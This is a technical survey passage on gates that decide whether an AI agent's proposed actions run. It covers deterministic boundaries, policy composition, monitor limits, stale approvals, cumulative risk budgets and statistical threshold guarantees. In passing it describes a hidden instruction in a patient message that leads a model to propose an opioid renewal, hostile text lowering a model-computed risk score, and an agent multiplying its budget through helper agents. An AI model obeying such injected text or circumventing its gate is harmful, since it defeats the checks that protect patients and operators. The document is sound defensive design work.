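A rule is *non-compensatory* if a good result on one condition cannot make up for failing another. *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) proposes such a gate, called Right-to-Act, and illustrates it with an online platform whose AI is about to disable a user's account. The system has flagged the account repeatedly, its behaviour resembles known abuse, the model's confidence is high, and there has been suspicious activity before. Together these signals exceed the threshold for suspension, so a rule that uses their weighted sum would disable the account. But nobody has checked the context, and the flags could come from a hacked device or from a group of users filing false reports. If checking the context is a required condition, Right-to-Act escalates the case or requests more information.

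To prove that a weighted sum differs from a non-compensatory rule, Lavi constructs an action that fails one required condition but reaches the pass mark on its other signals alone. The weighted sum permits this action, but the non-compensatory rule doesn't. Lavi concludes that no choice of weights can fix this unless the score becomes a set of hard constraints.

That conclusion holds only if the other signals can reach the pass mark on their own, which the proof assumes. For example, if five yes-or-no conditions are worth one point each, a weighted sum with a pass mark of four allows one failure, but raising the pass mark to five makes every condition required. Designers can test any scoring system by adding up the weights of every condition except the one that is supposed to be required. If the total reaches the pass mark, that condition is optional in practice.

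Required conditions also produce false alarms. If a gate has ten, and each wrongly fails in 2 percent of harmless cases independently of the others, the gate holds about 18 percent of harmless cases. Lavi does not say how to choose the conditions. The prescription gate keeps hard rules for a short list of facts and leaves everything else to the scores. This limits false alarms, but a danger missing from the list can affect the outcome only through a score.

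### Keeping the model's text out of the decision

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a design in which the language model cannot call tools directly. The model must choose from a finite list of action types and fill in the parameters. A checker that contains no language model then decides whether to allow the action, based on its type, its parameters and facts such as the user's identity. If the checker allows the action, a trusted adapter translates it into a real tool call.

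With this design, it can be proved that no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is off the action list or that the checker denies. The model can reach a tool only through the adapter, the adapter acts only on an "allow", and persuasive text has no influence on the function that produces it. Suppose a patient's message contains a hidden instruction to renew an opioid. The model may obey and propose the renewal, but the action list has no entry for controlled substances, so the adapter does not carry it out.

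This theorem assumes complete mediation. To establish it, engineers have to examine every network route, password and piece of software that could reach the tool. A gap in mediation contributed to the trading firm Knight Capital's losses in 2012.

The theorem also doesn't cover all of the prescription gate. If a language model computes the risk score after reading the patient's messages, a hostile message may still be able to lower the score. The drug list and the hard rule would still hold, provided their facts come from somewhere other than the model. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge a related limit of their architecture, which doesn't stop a user who is allowed to send email from sending a harmful one.

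### The encoded policy and the true inputs

In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) define an action as admissible if it meets every condition on identity, tools, data, budget, approval and so on, and its risk is at or below a ceiling. They prove that every action the gate admits meets all the conditions, and that the gate admits every action that meets them and has a risk below the ceiling. The second result rules out a gate that blocks everything, which would satisfy the first.

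The proof takes one line, because the conditions are the definition of "admissible". The theorem is therefore most useful as a specification against which testers can check whether real software permits anything inadmissible or fails to permit anything admissible.

The algebra also covers cases where several policies apply at once. Suppose a hospital allows 200 automatic renewals a day and a regulator allows 150, and each has its own list of permitted drugs and required approvals. The combined policy uses the lower limit, permits only drugs that are on both lists, and requires every approval that either body requires. Tripathi and colleagues prove that the combined policy is never more lenient than either original, and that any more lenient policy would violate at least one of them.

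None of this makes the policy a good one. If the hospital leaves a dangerous drug on its list, the gate must permit it. The inputs must also be true, and the paper separates that problem from the rule with an inequality:

$$
P(\text{unsafe permit}) \le P(\text{wrong inputs}) + P(\text{unsafe permit} \mid \text{correct inputs})
$$

Proofs about the gate can reduce the last term of the inequality to zero. But if the facts on file are wrong for 3 percent of patients, up to 3 percent of requests could still end in an unsafe permit. In the paper's evaluation, the system intervened on 94.8 percent of events that violated the policy, although the theorem allows no exceptions. Tripathi and colleagues use the inequality to explain the remaining failures, and list misclassified documents and outdated tool descriptions among the possible input errors.

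Inputs can also mislead when no single step has made an obvious mistake. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, give an invented example from insurance, where an application with three or more material exceptions must be escalated. The software finds four. One step treats two addresses as the same property, another removes a past loss as a duplicate, and a third dismisses a difference in floor area as too small to matter. The final rule therefore receives a count of one and does not escalate the application. It applied its threshold correctly, but earlier steps with no authority over escalation had already determined the outcome. Kurady and colleagues would have the gate recompute the count from the original evidence. This works if the policy defines what counts as an exception, but otherwise somebody still has to make the same judgments.

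### Policies that stopping cannot enforce

Even with perfect inputs, a gate cannot enforce every policy. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor can use only the steps taken so far, not future steps or what the program would have done in other circumstances.

Schneider proves that these monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that some identifiable bad thing never happens. A monitor checks one run of the program at a time, so the policy must be a condition on single runs. The program could end at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation that a later step might repair. And if the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Together, these three requirements define a safety property.

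"No chlorthalidone without a recent potassium test" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it. "Every patient eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because the answer may still come however long the patient has waited. In a similar example from Schneider, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything else before delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver.

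Rules about what may influence a decision are also outside the class. One example is a policy that a patient's ethnicity must not affect the outcome. No single decision shows whether it did, because that depends on what would have happened to an otherwise identical patient of another ethnicity. Auditors can test the system by changing the ethnicity field and rerunning the rule and the model, but a gate that only monitors actions can't run this test.

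Some safety properties can't be enforced either. A promise to answer every deferred request within 48 hours is a safety property, because a breach is clear as soon as the deadline passes. But a monitor can't enforce it because, as Schneider points out, a monitor can't stop time. The gate could refuse any request still unanswered at the deadline, which would technically count as an answer but leave the patient without tablets.

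Later researchers proved that monitors able to suppress actions and insert their own can enforce some policies beyond safety properties. A gate that holds an action and releases it later has a little of this ability, but it still can't produce a physician's answer.

### Approvals that go stale

The proofs about a gate's verdict apply when the gate decides, but the action happens later. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) separates three moments: an issuer approves an exact action in advance, a gate admits it, and an outside service carries it out. The action, the permission or the relevant facts can change between these moments. A renewal approved on Monday may be wrong by Thursday if the patient has a new diagnosis.

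In Wang's design, the issuer signs a pass that contains a fingerprint of the exact action, an expiry time and a single-use number. Before the request goes out, trusted software rebuilds the action from it, and the gate compares the rebuilt action with the pass. A single database transaction marks the number as used and writes a receipt. Changing even the size of a file requires a new pass.

Wang proves that if the gate admits an action, a full review at that moment would also have approved it. The result does not run the other way, because the gate may refuse actions that a reviewer would allow. It also depends on six assumptions, and Wang shows how breaking them defeats the guarantee:

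- A remote office has revoked the permission, but the gate's local copy is out of date.
- The policy depends on the recipient's balance, which the pass doesn't mention.
- The software checks one version of a request and sends another.
- Two regions keep separate lists of used numbers, so each accepts a copy of the same pass.

Testing also exposed an error in the gate's code. The gate read the clock before waiting for access to the database, so a pass could expire during the wait and still be accepted. Wang fixed this by reading the clock after the wait. The guarantee still ends at admission. If permission has to last until the action takes effect, the service that performs the action needs its own check or a promise that the facts will remain true until then.

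The same problem can arise inside a workflow. In another of Kurady and colleagues' examples, an insurer must refer any account with more than 250,000 dollars of past losses to a manager. The first document shows 210,000 dollars, so the account passes. A later document adds 75,000, bringing the total to 285,000, and nothing checks it again. Kurady and colleagues' remedy is to recompute the total at the final commitment. Yet they object to running the gate last, because a workflow may check several quantities that become final at different steps, so no position is late enough for all of them. But the final commitment comes after all those steps. Their stronger point is that a final check needs access to the whole record, which a check on a single step doesn't have.

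### Risk that accumulates

Suppose a gate permits 50 independent actions, each with a 1 percent risk of harm. The chance of at least one harm is

$$
1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.395
$$

or 39.5 percent, even though every action was within the permit threshold. The prescription gate cannot detect this because it has no memory of what it has already permitted.

Whether this is a fault depends on how the harms add up. If the 50 actions are renewals for 50 patients, the expected number of harmful ones is 0.5. The hospital's prescription gate counts a harmful renewal as a loss equal to 100 reviews, so the expected loss is 50 reviews, the same as reviewing every renewal. The hospital accepted this rate of harm when it chose that figure. The argument is much stronger when one failure ruins everything, as when 50 steps all change the same database, or when there is a limit on the total. Kurady and colleagues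 describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to 100 dollars per purchase and 250 dollars a day. Three purchases of 90 dollars are each within the purchase limit, but together they come to 270 dollars, which is over the daily limit.

*G-CARB* (2026) shows that an agent can have a low rate of harm per action and still have a high rate of harm per task. For example, if every task takes 20 steps and 60 percent of tasks end in a harmful step, with no harm before it, then at most 5 percent of the steps in any task are harmful, but most tasks do harm. A guarantee on the error rate therefore has to specify whether the rate is per action or per task.

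#### What a budget repairs

The remedy is to have the gate take past steps into account. This is compatible with Schneider's result, since a monitor can record those steps. One of his examples bars a program from sending messages once it has read a file. Basin et al. (2012) also count access rules that depend on history as safety properties.

The simplest version adds up the risk scores of the permitted actions and defers any action that would take the total above a budget $\beta$. Then

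$$
P(\text{at least one harm}) \le r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n \le \beta
$$

The actions need not be independent, as long as each score is the correct probability given everything that has happened so far. With a budget of 5 percent, the gate permits five actions with a risk of 1 percent each and defers the sixth. For the gate to permit all 50 at equal risk, each could have a risk of at most 0.1 percent.

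*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves a more general version, in which the gate deducts a cautious estimate of each action's cost from a starting balance. If an action costs more than the balance, the gate blocks it, replaces it with a safe default or asks a person. The balance never falls below zero, so the total deducted can't exceed the starting amount. According to the paper, this doesn't make outcomes better overall. For example, an expensive action may have no safer alternative, in which case the agent just stops working.

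*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests a shared budget in a simulation. Fifty purchasing agents may each place orders of up to 50,000 dollars, and their company can tolerate 250,000 dollars in unrecoverable losses. A price alert then gives all the agents a reason to buy at once. With limits only on the size of each order and each agent's rate of ordering, the fleet exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. A fleet of ten agents stayed within the tolerance, but a fleet of a thousand exceeded it by a factor of 48. With a shared budget, no run exceeded the tolerance.

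Halting the fleet once losses reached the limit worked less well than the shared budget. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when the system observed them immediately, and at 2.2 times when it observed them late, because the purchases had already gone through. The shared budget also worked better when an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into many small ones. Per-order limits let all of it through, but the budget let through only $459,000 because it counts the money at risk rather than the number of orders.

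#### What a budget costs

In that simulation, a budget equal to the company's tolerance let through all the routine purchases before the alert but only 14 percent of those after it. Actual losses stayed at about half of what the company could tolerate, because the gate counted 52 percent of each order's value against the budget, while the average unrecoverable loss was 25 percent. Larger budgets let through more orders, but above 1.5 times the tolerance, the risk of losses exceeding the tolerance grew.

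The guarantee applies to the charges, which may be wrong. If one event causes many purchases to fail together, or if somebody has classified a final sale as refundable, real losses can exceed the budget even though the total charged stays within it. Mohammadi regards setting the charges as the main unsolved problem.

A shared balance is also harder to build than a fixed threshold. If two requests arrive together and the gate checks both against the same balance before deducting either, both may pass when only one should. An agent with 100 dollars left could likewise multiply its budget by starting five helpers with a limit of 100 dollars each. Tripathi and colleagues require the gate to reserve each helper's share in one indivisible step, so that the shares never total more than the agent has left.

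Finally, a budget makes outcomes depend on the order of requests. Two patients with identical files may get different outcomes because one asked in the morning and the other asked after the budget had run out. The gate is still deterministic if the remaining budget counts as an input, but an auditor can replay the second decision only if the record includes the budget remaining at that moment.

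## Statistical guarantees on the error rate of permitted cases

The share of permitted cases that turn out to be harmful depends on how well the scores separate harmful cases from harmless ones. An institution can learn this only from past cases with known outcomes, not from proofs about the gate's rule. Several statistical methods use such cases to choose a threshold and bound its error rate.

### Counting errors

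The simplest case is a threshold that somebody fixed before looking at the data. If 1 percent of permitted renewals were harmful, the chance that 299 independent ones would all turn out harmless is

$$
0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495
$$

A service that follows up 299 permitted renewals and finds no harm can be 95 percent confident that the harm rate is below 1 percent. To claim a rate below 0.1 percent with the same confidence, it needs 2,995 renewals without harm. If the sample includes one harmful renewal, the service needs 473 cases to claim a rate below 1 percent, and if it includes two, it needs 628.

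Only permitted cases count towards these totals. If the gate permits 20 percent of requests, the service needs about 1,500 requests to collect 299 permitted renewals. Someone also has to check each renewal's outcome, since a patient who never complained may still have been harmed.

The calculation fails if the service tries many thresholds on the same cases and keeps the one that looks best. A threshold with a harm rate of exactly 1 percent has nearly a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, and each additional threshold tried adds another chance of this happening. Any method that chooses a threshold from data has to allow for the number of thresholds tried.

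### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start with a trained classifier and a confidence score for each of its answers. The user supplies $m$ labelled cases, a target error rate, and $\delta$, the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. The algorithm then searches for the loosest threshold that meets the target:

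1. Sort the cases by confidence, and use the confidence of the middle case as a trial threshold.
2. Count the cases at or above the threshold ($n$) and the errors among them ($k$).
3. Find the upper bound $b$ on the error rate that solves
$$
\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^{j} (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m \rceil}
$$
4. If $b$ is below the target, try a looser threshold, halfway through the remaining cases. Otherwise try a stricter one. Repeat from step 2 until there have been $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ rounds.

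The left side of the equation is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate were $b$. With $k = 0$, it is the same calculation as for the 299 renewals. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of rounds is meant to account for the repeated tries.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using about 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it. Their classifier was wrong on about 6.5 percent of all images. With a target error rate of 1 percent, it answered for 79 percent of the check images and was wrong on 0.92 percent of those. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it answered for only 21 percent with a target of 2 percent. The method can hold a weak classifier to a low error rate, but only by leaving most cases unanswered.

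The paper claims 99.9 percent confidence for these bounds, but its figures don't support that. At the 1 percent target, the threshold accepted about 3,911 of the images used to set it, with 31 errors. With those numbers, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5 percent, but the paper reports 0.99 percent. A bound of 0.99 percent would have only about 88 percent confidence, even for a single threshold fixed in advance.

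The proof also has a gap because it treats each trial threshold as fixed, when the error counts in earlier rounds determine which thresholds the search tries later. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of rounds may therefore be too small a correction.

### Learn then Test

Testing a list of thresholds that was fixed in advance avoids the gap. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each threshold as a hypothesis:

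1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the labelled cases.
2. For each candidate, suppose that its error rate is above the target $\alpha$. Compute a p-value, which here is the probability of seeing so few errors if the rate were exactly $\alpha$.
3. Accept the candidates whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the number of tests.
4. Use any accepted candidate, usually the loosest. If there are none, permit nothing.

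The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. *Fixed-sequence testing* instead starts with the most promising candidate, normally the strictest, compares each p-value with the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. This is valid because the procedure can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

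The following table shows a made-up example with 3,000 past renewals whose outcomes are known, a target harm rate of 1 percent among permitted renewals, and $\delta$ = 0.05.

| Permit if risk score is at most | Permitted | Harmful | Observed harm rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 400 | 0 | 0% | 0.018 | pass |
| 0.005 | 900 | 3 | 0.33% | 0.021 | pass |
| 0.010 | 1,500 | 8 | 0.53% | 0.037 | pass |
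| 0.020 | 2,000 | 17 | 0.85% | 0.30 | fail |
| 0.050 | 2,500 | 45 | 1.80% | none | not tested |

Fixed-sequence testing selects a threshold of 0.010, which permits half of the requests. The threshold of 0.020 fails even though its observed error rate is below 1 percent, because a threshold with a true rate of 1 percent would produce an observed rate this low about 30 percent of the time. With an observed rate of 0.85 percent, the service would need roughly 12,000 permitted cases to certify that the true rate is below 1 percent. A Bonferroni correction for five candidates would require a p-value of 0.01 or less, so no threshold would pass and the gate would permit nothing.

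The test cases must not have been used to fit the risk model. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) apply Learn then Test to language models that choose among fixed options, and they split each set of labelled cases in two. They fit the risk score and propose thresholds on the first half, then use the second half only for the test. This halves the sample, but a score tested on the cases used to fit it would look better than it is.

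### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simpler rule with a different guarantee. Let $\lambda$ measure how strict the gate is, and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on case $i$ at that strictness. The loss may never exceed $B$. It also must not rise as the gate gets stricter, and it must be at or below the target at the strictest setting. With $n$ labelled cases and an average loss of $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$, the algorithm is:

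1. Compute $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ for every setting of the gate.
2. Choose the least strict setting $\hat{\lambda}$ that satisfies
$$
\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha
$$
3. If no setting satisfies it, use the strictest.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most $\alpha$:

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[L_{n+1}(\hat{\lambda})\right] \le \alpha
$$

The term $B/(n+1)$ comes from assigning the next case the maximum loss, $B$. In the proof, the next case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ cases, so its expected loss cannot exceed the average loss calculated this way.

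For the prescription gate, the natural loss is 1 if the gate permits a harmful renewal and 0 otherwise. The rule then requires that one plus the number of harmful permitted cases, divided by one plus the number of all cases, be at most $\alpha$. In the made-up table, the threshold of 0.020 passes at 18/3,001, or 0.6 percent, and the threshold of 0.050 fails at 46/3,001, or 1.5 percent. Conformal risk control therefore selects 0.020, while Learn then Test, which controls a different quantity, stopped at 0.010 with the same data and the same nominal target of 1 percent.

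The guarantee requires that loss not rise as the gate gets stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. A hospital could break the condition without noticing if its loss also counted patients harmed by waiting for a physician, because a stricter gate would then reduce one part of the loss and increase the other. The hospital can restore the guarantee by replacing each case's loss with the worst loss it would have at that setting or any stricter one, but if delays cause much of the harm, there may be no setting that meets the target.

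*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. The first shows that monotone losses imply stability, and the second shows that stability implies risk control. A rule is stable, roughly, if adding one case hardly changes the loss at the setting the rule selects. A designer who can establish stability directly doesn't need the first step.

### Permitted and wrong, or wrong given permitted

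Conformal risk control limits the share of *all* requests that the gate permits and that prove harmful. Learn then Test, as used in the table, limits the share of *permitted* requests that prove harmful, which is the selective risk. The two are related by

$$
P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{permitted}) = \frac{P(\text{permitted and harmful})}{P(\text{permitted})}
$$

If a gate permits 20 percent of requests, and 1 percent of all requests are both permitted and harmful, then 5 percent of permitted requests are harmful. A vendor could truthfully report "an error rate of 1 percent" for this gate, but a patient whose renewal was automatically permitted would face five times that risk. The joint rate (1 percent) can help a hospital predict its total number of injuries, but it should not be used in place of the conditional rate (5 percent), especially when the gate permits few requests.

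The conditional error cannot simply be put into conformal risk control, because a stricter threshold can raise it. Suppose that a fault in the records gives some very sick patients the lowest risk scores. Among the 100 lowest-scoring renewals, five are harmful, and among the next 900, four are. Permitting all 1,000 gives a harm rate of 0.9 percent, while permitting only the 100 lowest-scoring gives 5 percent. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, calls such a range of scores an inversion zone and proves that raising a confidence threshold never lowers accuracy among accepted cases if and only if there are no inversion zones. Doku recommends looking for them in held-out data before deployment. The check takes little effort, but it may miss a zone among the very lowest risk scores because too few cases fall there.

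### Average guarantees and high-probability guarantees

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the expectation in conformal risk control is taken over both the next case and the random sample of past cases. If many hospitals each set a threshold from their own sample, the guarantee covers their average error rate, so some hospitals can be well above the target.

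An experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows how often a single calibration can exceed its limit. They set a limit of 10 percent on the share of polyp pixels that software misses in images of the gut, and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The share missed averaged 9.87 percent, within the limit as the theorem guarantees, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, the software missed more than 10 percent in about 45 percent of the splits. Some of that spread comes from the limited number of images used for checking, so the true risks varied less.

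Selection with guaranteed risk and Learn then Test aim for a stronger guarantee, that the error rate is within the target for at least a share $1-\delta$ of possible samples. A hospital needs this guarantee because it calibrates once and then uses the result for months. The stronger guarantee lowers coverage, as the made-up table shows, and it does not limit how high the error rate can be in the remaining share $\delta$.

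### Guarantees for groups and individuals

All of these bounds apply to the average harm rate across patients. Suppose 95 percent of permitted patients have a harm rate of 0.6 percent and the other 5 percent, who have kidney disease, have a rate of 8 percent. The overall rate is 0.97 percent, so the gate meets a 1 percent target even though the rate for patients with kidney disease is eight times that target.

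The hospital can certify a threshold for each group separately, but every group needs its own 299 harmless permitted cases. If there are ten groups and the hospital wants 95 percent confidence that all ten error rates are below 1 percent, Bonferroni's correction raises the number to 528 per group. A group of patients with a rare disease may never have that many cases. The hospital can't guarantee an error rate for each individual patient without further assumptions, because no patient has hundreds of identical predecessors.

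### Exchangeability

Past and future cases are *exchangeable* if shuffling their order would not change the probability of the data. Independent draws from one unchanging population are exchangeable. Conformal risk control needs only exchangeability, while Learn then Test and the method of Geifman and El-Yaniv assume independent draws.

The assumption can fail if a prescription service adds a drug to its list or if patients learn which answers get an automatic renewal. It can also fail from the start if the labelled cases are unrepresentative. For example, a service that knows outcomes only for renewals its old gate permitted has no data on the cases that a looser threshold would add. It can get that data by having physicians judge a random sample of all requests, though this takes their time and they will sometimes disagree about what counts as harmful.

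Without exchangeability, the joint error rate can exceed the bound by as much as the population has changed. Suppose all past cases come from one population and all new cases from another, and no event's probability differs between the two by more than 2 percentage points. The joint error rate can then rise by at most 2 points, from a target of 1 percent to 3 percent. At 20 percent coverage, 15 percent of permitted cases could then be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a bound for the case where every past case may come from a different population. This bound adds up the differences between each past case's population and the new case's, so a thousand differences of 0.1 points total 100 points and make it useless.

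If the change is known, the hospital can correct for it by weighting past cases. For example, if patients over 75 grow from 10 to 30 percent of requests, each past case from that group counts three times and each other case counts 0.78 times. This assumes that patients of a given kind are as likely to come to harm as before, so it can correct for an older population but not for a contaminated batch of tablets, which would change the risk itself. After this weighting, 1,000 past cases provide only as much information as roughly 690 unweighted ones.

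No such correction exists for changes that nobody anticipated. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes that a guarantee against arbitrary change must either assume some structure or give up on acting in every case. Saeed and colleagues do some of both. They certify a separate threshold for each kind of data they know, assign each input to the kind it most resembles, and apply the stricter of two general thresholds to inputs that resemble none. They state that no guarantee is possible for unseen kinds of data. In some tests on shifted data, their error rates exceeded the target.

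### Extensions to changing data

Recent methods replace the single calibration with continual checking. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) computes a bound on selective risk that is *anytime-valid*, meaning that it holds at all times simultaneously, so an operator can check it as often as they like without weakening it. The method needs correct labels for a random sample of cases in every time window and a minimum coverage. Coverage must not be too low because selective risk is the joint error rate divided by coverage. If the joint error rate is uncertain by 0.1 percentage points and the gate permits 2 percent of cases, the selective risk is uncertain by 5 percentage points.

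*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) deals with a language model that keeps training while people use it. The system withholds every answer until there is enough evidence to certify a threshold, and then releases answers whose estimated risk is low enough. A verifier judges each answer, including the withheld ones. That is feasible for mathematics problems with known solutions or code with automatic tests, but not for a prescription service, because nobody observes how a patient would have fared if the gate had permitted the renewal it held back.

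A system can also change its own data, for example when an assistant's answers affect which questions people ask next. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) covers such changes, but its experiments check the risk at each checkpoint separately. This is weaker than a guarantee for the whole run, because the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of checkpoints, just as it does with the number of permitted actions.

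### Extensions to language-model answers and agents

The counting methods work as well for language models as long as somebody can mark each answer right or wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) estimates the error rate at each uncertainty threshold, computes an upper confidence bound, and selects the largest threshold whose bound meets the target error rate. This method is close to the one Geifman and El-Yaniv used for images.

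Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025) argue in *LEC* that such bounds are too conservative, and they offer a simpler rule. It scores each accepted calibration answer 1 if wrong and 0 if right, subtracts the target error rate $\alpha$ from each score, and adds up the results. It then selects the loosest threshold at which the total is at most −1. In the made-up table, the threshold of 0.020 passes because its total is 17 − 20 = −3. With no errors, 100 accepted answers are enough for a 1 percent target, while a 95 percent confidence bound requires 299. In their experiments, observed error stayed below the target, and the rule accepted 9 percent more correct answers to trivia questions than methods based on confidence bounds.

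The theorem states that the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over calibration samples, is at most $\alpha$, which can't be true in general. Suppose the uncertainty scores are useless, so that 2 percent of answers are wrong at every score, and the target $\alpha$ is 1 percent. At least 13 percent of large calibration samples will begin by chance with 100 correct answers, and the rule then accepts a threshold. Every answer it accepts has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, so the average error rate among accepted answers is also 2 percent.

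No rule can guarantee a low error rate among the cases it permits unless it permits nothing or makes further assumptions, because a bad model can produce any record of success by luck. Learn then Test gives a weaker guarantee, which allows a bad threshold to pass in up to a share $\delta$ of samples. The guarantee of conformal risk control counts all cases, including those from calibrations that permitted nothing.

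Later work addresses part of the problem. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that the standard finite-sample result requires a monotone loss, and LEC's loss is not monotone. It guarantees control only in the limit as the calibration set grows, so a hospital with 500 cases gets no firm guarantee. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) keep a finite-sample guarantee, but they start from an "anchor", a strict threshold known to be safe by some margin, and certify only limited loosening from there. Establishing that margin takes separate data, so the advantage over an ordinary confidence bound may be smaller than LEC suggested.

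*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies conformal risk control to an agent's whole task instead of a single answer. It scores completed runs and selects the largest threshold whose corrected risk is below the target. During a new run, a score over the threshold makes the agent stop, search again, use a safer tool or ask a person. Bounding the risk per task avoids the problem of small risks accumulating over many steps, but each labelled case is an entire run, which takes much longer to judge. The recorded runs also show only what happened without the intervention. Stopping a run has a predictable effect, but somebody has to run the task again to learn whether a second search would have helped.

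## Whether thresholds hold on new data

A threshold that met its error target on past cases may miss it on new ones because its designers fitted it too closely to the past cases or because the new cases are different. Statistical guarantees rule out both problems by assumption, for example by requiring past and new cases to be exchangeable. Researchers can find out how serious the problems are in practice if they choose a threshold using one set of recorded cases and test it unchanged on another.

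### Thresholds that fit old cases too closely

Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, ran such a test on Laya, a small public model that answers set questions about business records, such as how severe a security incident is. The test data contain 400 cases from four kinds of work, with five questions per case. Nandakishore used half of the cases for calibration and half for evaluation, and wrote down the procedure before fitting anything:

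1. Fit a calibrator, which turns the model's confidence into a more accurate probability, on the 1,000 calibration decisions.
2. On the same 1,000 decisions, find the lowest of twelve candidate thresholds at which no more than 10 percent of the permitted answers are wrong.
3. Apply that threshold once to the evaluation half.

The procedure selected a threshold of 0.70. On the calibration half, the gate permitted 64.4 percent of answers, and 9.16 percent of those were wrong. On the evaluation half, it permitted 67.2 percent, and 13.99 percent of those were wrong. The 95 percent confidence interval for the evaluation error rate is 11.4 to 16.9 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the miss.

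The evaluation half could have been harder, but a later check showed that it wasn't. Nandakishore compared the error rates in the two halves when the gate permits the 64.4 percent of answers with the highest confidence:

| Confidence used for the ranking | Errors, calibration half | Errors, evaluation half |
|---|---|---|
| Model's original confidence | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| Confidence after the calibrator | 9.2% | 13.0% |

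The calibrator improved the ranking by five points on the calibration half, which was used to fit it, and not at all on the evaluation half. It was an isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve that can bend in many places, with a separate curve for each answer position in each type of question. These flexible curves pushed many of the calibration half's wrong answers below the threshold. The threshold search counted only the errors that remained, so it underestimated how many to expect on new cases. The written procedure favoured a flexible calibrator because it chose among six methods by how well they fitted the calibration half. A calibrator with a single parameter did much better. With a threshold of 0.75, its error rate was 9.4 percent on the calibration half and 10.0 percent on the evaluation half.

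Nandakishore also tried a stricter threshold rule, which requires the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the calibration error to be below 10 percent. The original threshold of 0.70 fails this test, with an upper bound of 11.6 percent, and the stricter rule selects 0.80 instead. At 0.80, the gate permits 53.4 percent of answers in the evaluation half, and 10.1 percent of those are wrong, which is within sampling error of the target.

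This repair is incomplete. The upper bound at 0.80 was 8.6 percent, lower than the 10.1 percent the gate later produced. Chance could explain a difference of that size, but the bound also accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for the calibrator having been fitted to that same sample. Nandakishore's other suggestion addresses this directly by fitting the calibrator on one part of the calibration data and choosing the threshold on the other. Both the single-parameter calibrator and the stricter rule looked good only after the evaluation results were known, so they still need to be tested on fresh cases.

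In a second run, Nandakishore retrained the model and chose a threshold on 240 separate cases. The error rate rose from 8.66 percent on those cases to 10.28 percent on the 400 test cases, an increase small enough to be due to chance. In both runs, an error means that Laya's answer differed from another language model's on an invented case. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about real invoices, but comparing them still helps show whether a threshold holds on new cases.

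The experiment also shows that a threshold has to be chosen again whenever the calibrator changes. Laya's original confidence scores are too low, so a threshold of 0.70 on those scores permits only 18.8 percent of the evaluation answers, of which 0.5 percent are wrong. A vendor who added the calibrator and left the threshold at 0.70 would more than triple the number of automatic decisions and raise their error rate to 14 percent.

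#### A gate scored on the decisions used to set it

*Escaping the Agreement Trap*, a paper by Reddit researchers, reports results for its gate only on the same past moderation decisions used to compare several settings and choose the gate's two thresholds. At the chosen setting, the gate would automate 78.6 percent of those decisions. An AI auditor judged whether the community's written rules could justify each decision, and found 5.66 percent indefensible overall and 2.72 percent indefensible among the automated decisions. The gate had not controlled any live moderation when the paper appeared.

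These figures probably make the gate look better than it is, because a community can qualify on as few as 25 decisions. If 85 percent of a community's decisions are defensible in the long run, a sample of 25 has about a one in four chance of showing 90 percent or more, which is enough to pass the defensibility threshold. Some communities therefore pass by luck, and a smaller share of their later decisions will be defensible than in the sample.

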